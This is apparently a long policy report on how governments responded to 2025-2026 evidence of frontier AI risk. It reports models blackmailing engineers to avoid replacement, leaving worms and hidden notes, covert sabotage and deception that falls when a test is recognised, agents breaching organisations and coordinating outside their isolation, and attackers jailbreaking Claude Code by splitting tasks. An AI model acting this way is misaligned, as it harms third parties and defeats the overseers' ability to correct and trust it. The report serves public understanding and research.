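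Anthropic measured plans, answers and designs, and assumed that these gave some indication of whether a person could carry out an attack. It acknowledged that it did not know how important hands-on laboratory skill was. Its estimate of the real-world effect came from a probabilistic model, and it kept some thresholds and results secret. It was less worried about cyber attacks. Opus 4 solved 22 of the 39 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, and the company concluded that the model's hacking ability was not catastrophically dangerous.

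### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first OpenAI product rated "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) bases the rating mainly on a trend. Earlier models were already on the cusp of "High", and each new one came a little closer, so small steps could cross the threshold without any single test showing it.

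ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, although the much older GPT-4o had already beaten the human average. On questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, it scored higher than the other models but below the median scientist with a PhD. It improved most on questions whose answers were in obscure publications. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten such questions that OpenAI's o3 usually got wrong. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

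OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, particularly for people who already had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a moderately experienced person back by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

In another test, contractors with science backgrounds outside biology took quizzes on making abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. Average scores were 44.7% on abrin and 37.8% on anthrax with search engines alone, and 50.5% and 36.9% with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had designed the test to detect only a large effect, so a modest one remains possible. The contractors used ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on, so their scores reflect the safeguards as well as the model's knowledge.

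*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, observed that OpenAI was relying for the first time on safeguards, not just a lack of dangerous ability, to argue that a product was safe. OpenAI ran an automated monitor that reviewed conversations about biology. On a deliberately hard set of examples, it caught 84% of the dangerous ones, leaving the rest to other layers of protection.

CAISI and UK AISI tested the safeguards before release. Over four rounds, the testers found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI had given UK AISI information that a real attacker would not have, including the monitors' reasoning. Three weeks after the release, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next flagship model, the same precautionary rating, according to the *GPT-5* system card.

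### The British figures and the laboratory trial

UK AISI published its own test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It found that people without biology training were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus with AI and the internet as with the internet alone. The best models also gave better advice on failed experiments than scientists with PhDs did.

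Models completed about half of UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber security tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete tasks that normally require ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months.

UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but some systems had become much harder to break. Its experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. This is the best public evidence that developers' precautions were improving, though most of it concerns biological misuse, where companies had worked hardest.

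These biological tests mostly covered only written procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. Some had AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

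The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the range around that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The trial was also too small to measure an effect on finishing, which was rare. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, compared with five in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

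Even a modest gain on each task could matter, because an attacker has to succeed at all of them. In a hypothetical case, an attacker with a 50% chance at each of five steps would complete all five about 3% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 60%, the attacker would complete them nearly 8% of the time.

Still, this was the only trial of its kind, and it is the best reason to think that the planning tests overstated the danger from novices in 2025. People with AI wrote much better plans, but that advantage largely disappeared in the laboratory. The result also supports the companies' decision to describe their ratings as precautionary. It provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills, or about newer models.

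### The espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

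The attackers got past Claude's training by breaking each attack into small tasks that looked harmless. They also claimed to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It ran mostly ordinary open-source tools.

Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which came too fast for people to make by hand. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The percentage therefore measures labour rather than decision-making. People still chose the targets, approved each move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. In a shorter post, Anthropic estimated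 that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

Anthropic also reported that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its work. The company was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state, but it did not publish the evidence. It could see only how its own product was used, and it assumed that other companies' models were open to the same misuse. A day after publication, it corrected the shorter post, which had claimed "thousands of requests per second", to say that there were thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

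Security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Critics in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the company had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search for the same intruder. Without these, outsiders could not check the account. Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, doubted that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarised other findings that AI agents could not yet carry out several steps without human help and were not much better than decades-old hacking tools. The Chinese foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

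The researchers' doubts about autonomy have held up poorly, since the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 showed that agents can now chain many steps together. The attack does not confirm the percentage Anthropic gave for 2025, which still rests on the company's interpretation of its own logs. Like Vance in Paris, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned motives, telling Senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

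The attackers in this campaign stole information, which is far less severe than causing mass casualties. The campaign is still relevant to catastrophic risk because they got around a careful developer's safeguards, and because someone could use the same method to do physical damage.

### What officials did in 2025

The table separates what officials did because of a finding from what they had already arranged.

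| Finding | Official action | Was the finding the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May | American and British institutes tested the model before release | No, they tested under existing agreements |
| Claude Opus 4, May | California's working group cited the precaution in June | Partly; the group was already at work and used it as new evidence |
| ChatGPT agent, July | CAISI and UK AISI attacked the safeguards before release | No, this was part of a longer collaboration |
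| Both biological ratings | The American plan called for DNA screening in July | No, an earlier order already required it |
| Espionage campaign, November | A House committee wrote to three companies and held a hearing | Yes, the committee cited Anthropic's report |

The American Action Plan, which came out two months after Opus 4 and six days after ChatGPT agent, warns of the same biological danger, but neither its text nor its footnotes mention the two ratings. Trump's December order, the other main American policy text that followed, does not mention them either. Officials may have commented on them elsewhere.

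Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traces the plan's DNA screening proposal to Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed on 5 May, 17 days before Anthropic released Opus 4. That order renewed part of Biden's revoked order on AI. The plan's proposal that DNA suppliers share data about suspicious customers was more original. Hopkins, who works on biosecurity policy, explains that an attacker can split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, none of which would recognise its own fragment. Her centre had recommended such data sharing, and she thought Congress would probably have to fund it.

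The May order gave the government until 1 August 2025 to publish updated screening rules. A limited search found no updated rules and no sign of a working data-sharing scheme. This is weak evidence that officials made little progress, though an administration that considered the danger urgent would have had good reason to publicise any progress it made.

On 26 November, within two weeks of the espionage report, three Republican chairmen on the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange, which sells quantum-safe encryption, to testify. The committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) cited Anthropic's findings as the reason for the request. The committee's letter to Anthropic described "an urgent need" to understand the findings better.

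Logan Graham, who runs the team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared at a House hearing on 17 December. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the cyber security subcommittee, warned that "if we don't get this right, we're screwed", according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. In *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (2025), the committee's senior Democrat also took the report as evidence of how quickly AI was changing cyber attacks. Members of both parties thus accepted a developer's account of severe misuse, but the hearing was held to gather information and placed no new duty on developers.

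Graham (2025) stated in his disclosure form for the hearing that Anthropic's testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI were voluntary and unpaid. The testing helped patch seven attacks, but the agreements depended on the companies' willingness to continue them.

### Cyber ratings in 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first "High" rating for cyber risk, again as a precaution. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level, in a post called *Path to Astra*. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" in cyber security if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development because it could do damage inside the company.

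This rating came seven months after the first, and this time OpenAI did not describe it as merely precautionary. In August it had written that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. In September it restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and began selling a version that refuses advanced requests.

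The biological findings also changed. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The concern had moved from the novices studied in the laboratory trial to skilled groups, which no published trial has tested.

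A limited search found no government that gave the "Critical" rating as its reason for acting in the month that followed. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack. The British government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier models, more than a year after the date by which ministers had promised to consult on one. On 28 September UK AISI reported on its tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters off. In 29% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack on targets it had not been assigned, compared with 6% for an earlier OpenAI model.

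The next day Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. California's disclosure rules, in force since January 2026, barred a company from hiding a result like Astra's, but no American official, state or federal, had clear legal power to stop the release because of it.

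## Developers' findings on misalignment

In 2025, developers published tests of whether models would act against the wishes of the people running them, as well as biological tests of what a person could do with a model's help. The former are evidence about loss of control, but the situations were fictional, which limits the conclusions anyone can draw from the results.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

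The system card for Claude Opus 4 contains Anthropic's first detailed assessment of misalignment in one of its models. In one group of tests, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and could read the office email. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

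In test runs, Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair unless the engineer cancelled plans to replace it. It did so in 84% of runs even when emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values.

Anthropic designed the scenario to elicit blackmail. When Opus 4 had other ways to try to save itself, such as sending pleas to managers, it strongly preferred them. The researchers removed those options, so it could only blackmail an engineer or accept its replacement.

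Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4 deceived people strategically more than any other model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading computer worms or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, though these attempts probably would not have worked. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

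Anthropic blamed most of this behaviour on the early version's tendency to obey harmful instructions, which further training reduced. It believed the final model behaved about as well as its predecessors, but had no results from Apollo's tests on that model. It concluded that Opus 4 posed no major new risk, partly because the model showed no consistent harmful aim and was bad at hiding what it did.

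### The same test on sixteen models

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* then tested similar scenarios on 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. It varied two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal, usually to serve American interests, and a new company strategy. For some of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which the model resorted to blackmail.

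| Model | Both pressures | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the models did not blackmail people simply because they could. The differences between models are less reliable, because Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave and did not search for the prompts that would work best on the others. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama's blackmail rate to 12%.

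Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a scenario that Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models tested also cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die.

All these rates describe what a model does once it is in a particular situation. The chance of real harm is roughly

s × m × e

where s is the chance that a working system gets into such a situation, m is the chance that it then misbehaves, and e is the chance that nobody stops it. The experiments measured only m. Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved this way, and thought its exact scenarios unlikely, but expected s to grow as companies gave agents more work and less supervision.

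The post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends this kind of test. Crash tests are contrived too, and engineers use them to learn how a car behaves in a collision, though not how often drivers crash.

A separate difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. In 500 further runs, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether its situation was real. Opus 4 used blackmail in 21 of the 324 runs in which it called the situation a test (6.5%) and in 59 of the 107 in which it called the situation real (55.1%). If it believed what it said, the experiments may have understated how badly it would behave in a real situation. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and Anthropic did not claim to know what Opus 4 believed.

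### Models that noticed the test

In September, OpenAI and Apollo studied test recognition more closely in research on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. Because nobody can observe scheming directly, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports such actions in Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

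They then trained versions of the two OpenAI models to read rules against deception and reason about them before acting. In more than 180 test environments that differed from those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. On prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

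One possible reason is that the trained models had become more likely to recognise the tests. The researchers checked whether this mattered by editing the models' written reasoning. Deleting remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and inserting such remarks made them less common. Ordinary training to make models more capable also made them more likely to recognise tests, so the problem would probably grow even without training against deception.

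The result is a problem for a government that wants to rely on testing, because a falling rate of deception could mean either that developers have solved the problem or that models have learned to behave well when tested. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that models already in use could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming, and called this a future risk. It also urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable, since much of the study depended on reading it.

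### What Congress did with the findings

On 5 June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times against the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and asked Congress for transparency rules instead. He used his company's findings to support his argument, describing an internal test of Anthropic's newest model, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

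The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows the clearest trace of this research in a federal bill. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September, twelve days after OpenAI and Apollo published. The bill would have the Energy Department test the largest models and collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding a system's real abilities and objectives or undermining a shutdown mechanism.

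The bill cites no developer's study, but bills seldom cite research. Its vocabulary almost certainly came from people who study misalignment. Apollo had already used "scheming" in a 2024 paper, so the senators or their staff may not have taken the word from the September study.

Unlike the American Action Plan, the bill would have created a government programme to assess how likely loss of control is. Developers could not have released a covered model without taking part, and violations would have carried fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill did not set a standard that models had to pass. The Energy Department would have reported the results to Congress and recommended permanent rules.

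The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is much too broad for assessing the risk of catastrophe. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, including a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. Officials would learn little about catastrophe from statistics based on this definition unless they sorted the incidents by severity.

Hawley's reasons for the bill went well beyond misalignment. According to FedScoop, he said that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) contrasted the proposal with White House warnings that regulation could hold back innovation and help China. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired.

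Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 the same day. The law's reporting rule on deceptive models would not have covered the 2025 experiments, because researchers had designed them to provoke deception.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Vance hinted at it in Paris when he said that market leaders often asked for safety rules. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of it.

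On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay he had first given as a speech. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), he called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and said that he was deeply afraid of where it was heading. In a preamble to the essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) explained that his argument did not depend on AI being conscious. Models' awareness of their situation frightened him because it pointed to something complicated inside them that people could neither fully explain nor predict.

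Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" damaging start-ups (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He did not mention an experiment or dispute a result in the two sentences Lee quotes.

Some evidence supports him. Anthropic had campaigned against the freeze on state laws and supported SB 53, which adds little burden for Anthropic because it mostly requires what leading developers already did. It also designed its own blackmail tests and adjusted them until its models misbehaved, as a company trying to frighten legislators could have done.

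The claim about the "regulatory frenzy" is much weaker, because very few state bills in 2025 concerned frontier models, and the senator who wrote SB 53 had already proposed a stricter law in 2024.

Large developers were also divided over safety rules. Microsoft and Meta made the freeze on state laws a top priority, though they should have welcomed safety rules if those rules mainly protected big companies. SB 53 exempts nearly every start-up from its main duties. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported Amodei's later statement that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. That is the company's own account, but anyone can check the exemptions in the laws it backed.

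Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered Sacks's post a week later, mainly by stressing his agreement with the administration, including Vance. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Neither reply establishes whether Anthropic's warnings were sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also made an argument about motives, calling the idea that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for those who want AI to move faster.

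A company's motive for publishing a result is a reason to check it, but the motive matters less if outsiders can do the checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would publish an alarming finding 90% of the time if the effect were real and 30% of the time if it were a product of bad methods. Publication then triples the odds that the effect is real. If outsiders can rerun the experiment, publishing a bad result becomes risky, so the 30% might fall to 5%, and publication would multiply the odds by 18.

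Anthropic released the code for its 16-model experiments, in which its own best model looked as bad as any competitor's. OpenAI, a direct rival, used different tests and found covert behaviour in both Claude and its own models. Together, these facts make it hard to dismiss the basic finding that models sometimes act against instructions under pressure. Anthropic's motive is more relevant to its choice of scenario and to the importance that Clark and Amodei publicly attached to the results.

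Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the White House. Kahn reports that Sacks called a proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, and warned of long queues of models awaiting approval. That objection concerns the burden of licensing, and it could be right even if every warning about misalignment were sincere.

### Agents outside the laboratory

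By then there was evidence from outside the invented scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When its volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. The harm was small, but the tactic was much like the blackmail in Anthropic's fictional office.

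Lynch and colleagues also found new failures in simulations. In more than half of its runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment it had objected to, while most other models never sabotaged the work covertly. They warned against ranking models by these results because they had searched for failures, using prompts adapted to particular models. They wrote that Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. One of the researchers, Robert Kirk, works at UK AISI, so a British government body took part in this research alongside the developers.

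The attack on Hugging Face, during OpenAI's July test of its agents' hacking ability, was far more serious. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It also reported that about 700 had joined the attack, and thought they had mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

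Nobody had threatened OpenAI's agents with replacement or made them choose between blackmail and defeat. Their behaviour seems closer to an older problem, in which systems pursue a reward in ways their developers did not intend. The attack therefore does not confirm the blackmail results, but it shows that capable agents can do unauthorised harm to an outsider without anyone designing a scenario to provoke it. Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu news agency.

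Kahn reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, added stricter isolation, and began monitoring models' reasoning more closely. The monitoring depends on models continuing to write down honest, readable reasoning, and OpenAI had warned in a study that this might not last.

### How governments reacted

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports it would let the Department of Homeland Security order large developers to slow or shut down a dangerous model. Grounds for an order could include a model's attempts to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order, much the same behaviour researchers had been testing for. Lieu cited the attack and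 said powerful systems "can go rogue" and resist human intervention.

Such an order would do little about open-weight models that people had already downloaded, or about a copy that had escaped to someone else's computers.

The Trump administration had already temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. Politico attributed this and similar action against OpenAI to possible security risks. The restriction worried the British government, and officials began studying how losing access to American models would affect Britain's economy and national security, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarised.

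In September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

Trump called the White House accord of 29 September "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Nobody can enforce it in court, so it would not stop a company from releasing a model that had deceived its operators in tests.

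## How much evidence should be required before acting

People who accepted the same test results in 2025 often disagreed about what to do because they wanted different amounts of proof before a government acted. Governor Newsom had vetoed California's first frontier bill partly because it lacked an empirical analysis. Clifford asked Britain to invest heavily in AI based on a judgement about the future. Each position depends on a view of whether acting too soon or waiting too long would do more harm.

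### Clifford's asymmetric bet

Clifford conceded in the UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan that nobody could be certain what AI would look like in ten years. He then argued from these premises:

1. Experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue.
2. If it does, a country with a stake in advanced AI will help shape science, technology and work, while a country without one will leave those decisions to others.
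3. If it slows, Britain will still gain from using today's systems and from its investment in infrastructure and skilled people.

He concluded that the risks from "underinvesting and underpreparing" seemed much greater than the risks from the opposite. This is the "asymmetric bet".

Clifford called the first premise his own judgement and cited no survey for it. He was right that AI would keep improving quickly. The third premise is less secure, because a country that builds data centres for demand that never arrives loses much of the money. Clifford did not estimate that loss or the gain.

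The larger gap in Clifford's argument is that AI does no severe harm in either of his two futures. He compared levels of investment, so a government could follow his advice in full whether it spent a great deal on preventing catastrophe or nothing at all. "Underpreparing" could include doing too little on safety, and Clifford did want more money for UK AISI, but his argument gives no way to decide how much.

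The same reasoning supports spending on safety. A government that pays for precautions wastes a modest sum if AI turns out to be harmless, but may prevent a disaster if it turns out to be dangerous. Clifford's first premise strengthens this case, because more capable systems could also give more help to someone planning a cyber or biological attack.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and his colleagues described an "evidence dilemma". Precautions based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make a response impossible if AI's abilities improved suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* added that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

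Choosing between acting early and waiting for more evidence is hardest when a risk appears quickly. For example, student cheating with AI went from negligible to widespread within a year. Schools could respond afterwards because they can recover from cheating, but a government could not respond to an engineered epidemic in the same way.

Bengio and his colleagues thought that early warning systems might reduce the dilemma. Some of these systems require precautions when new evidence of danger appears, so a developer can proceed if nobody has found any. Others require the developer to provide evidence of safety before release. Neither national plan required this of developers.

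### When a cheap precaution pays

The evidence required before acting depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, the value American regulators use, the loss would be $10 trillion. Suppose also that a cheap precaution, such as having twenty developers each spend $10 million a year on tests and reports, costs $200 million a year and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, while a costly one delays products, costs $20 billion a year and cuts the chance by half.

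The table gives the expected cost per year, counting both the deaths and the precaution. All the probabilities and effects are invented.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Do nothing | Cheap precaution | Costly precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion | $20.1 billion |
| 1 in 5,000 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $21 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $9.2 billion | $25 billion |
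| 1 in 200 | $50 billion | $45.2 billion | $45 billion |
| 1 in 50 | $200 billion | $180.2 billion | $120 billion |

The cheap precaution pays once the yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. In general, a precaution beats doing nothing when the chance is above

C / (r × L)

where C is its cost, r is the share of the risk it removes and L is the loss. The costly precaution becomes the best choice only at about 1 in 200, so it needs a danger roughly 25 times as likely. An official can therefore reasonably support a reporting rule on evidence that would be far too weak to justify a ban. The economist Charles Jones made a similar point to Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, where he said that nobody needs to believe the probability is 90% before wanting to act.

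The result is just as sensitive to r, the share of the risk that a precaution removes. If the cheap precaution removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would be worth taking only if the probability of harm were above 1 in 50. Nobody has measured r for any AI safety rule, so sceptics have a respectable argument even if they accept that the danger is real.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, worked out when a country should spend nothing. In his model, that is the best choice if

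ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ (xi) is the share of the preventable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP. Jones's main example has a 1% risk of extinction, half of it preventable, which makes W about 0.6. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, the product is 3, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. If spending worked a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

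Jones then ran ten million simulations, drawing his assumptions at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. Even so, the results show that someone who wants to spend nothing must defend a very low estimate of either the danger or the effect of spending.

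The table also leaves out the deaths that a delay might cause. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) put numbers on his earlier point that medical gains could justify more risk. If AI brought only growth of 10% a year, people for whom the value of extra consumption falls quickly should accept a one-time extinction risk of 2% or less. If AI also halved the death rate, they should accept about 25%. Evidence on what AI will do for medicine therefore matters a great deal to decisions about costly rules, but much less to decisions about a reporting rule, which delays almost nothing.

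### The quarrel over evidence-based policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments that demand strong evidence before any regulation may never get it. They were answering people such as Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman who had written that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk.

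Their main reason was that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Many AI researchers also work for the companies or take their money. And a record without accidents can mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions did before it exploded on its tenth.

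Casper and his colleagues also printed Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, with the names removed, and invited readers to guess which was which. The passages are hard to tell apart. Like the California working group, Casper and his colleagues chose past cases in which the danger turned out to be real. People can also ask for more evidence when an alarm is false, so the resemblance can't show whether the danger from AI is real.

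Casper and colleagues also criticized a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. They found its milestones unworkably vague and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed their ties to companies. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but like Sacks's charge against Anthropic, it does not show that the conclusion is wrong.

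In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, most of them from the 2024 group, published an article in *Science* that was much closer to Casper's position. This time they listed their company ties. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used appeals to evidence to justify inaction, and recommended that governments produce evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring disclosure, monitoring harms and protecting independent researchers.

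The remaining disagreement was mostly about how to decide which companies must comply. The *Science* paper warned against relying only on the computing power or money spent on training a model, since neither is a good measure of danger. Casper and colleagues accepted that these measures are a poor basis for a ban but defended them for reporting duties, where a mistake means a company does unnecessary paperwork.

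Bommasani and his co-authors also observed that standards of evidence differ between fields. In health policy, evidence usually means trials or observed outcomes, while economic policy also accepts forecasts. British ministers accepted a forecast when they quoted the IMF on productivity. An official who relies on such a forecast, but rejects warnings of catastrophe because nobody has observed one, holds claims of danger to a stricter standard than claims of benefit.

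By October, the debate had turned to who should judge the evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites both sides and would give the leading role to one of the main machine learning conferences. Casper and his colleagues had already objected to such a plan because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference.

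### The case for waiting

Tiny probabilities can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. Suppose the catastrophe in the table killed all eight billion people alive, with each life still valued at $10 million. The costly precaution would then be better than doing nothing if the yearly chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 2 million. Counting a hundred times as many future people lowers that threshold to about 1 in 200 million. Nobody can distinguish such a chance from zero. An opponent could also claim a 1 in 2 million chance that the precaution itself would cause extinction, for instance by delaying a defence against an engineered disease.

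Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept much of this objection. Longtermism gives great weight to the interests of people in the far future, and they say one prominent longtermist argument would require reducing extinction risk even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices. Democratic governments cannot use such an argument. But Shulman and Thornley also find that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes without it. The objection hardly applies to Jones, whose main example counts only people alive today and assumes a 1% risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that these estimates are guesses, but they are not tiny.

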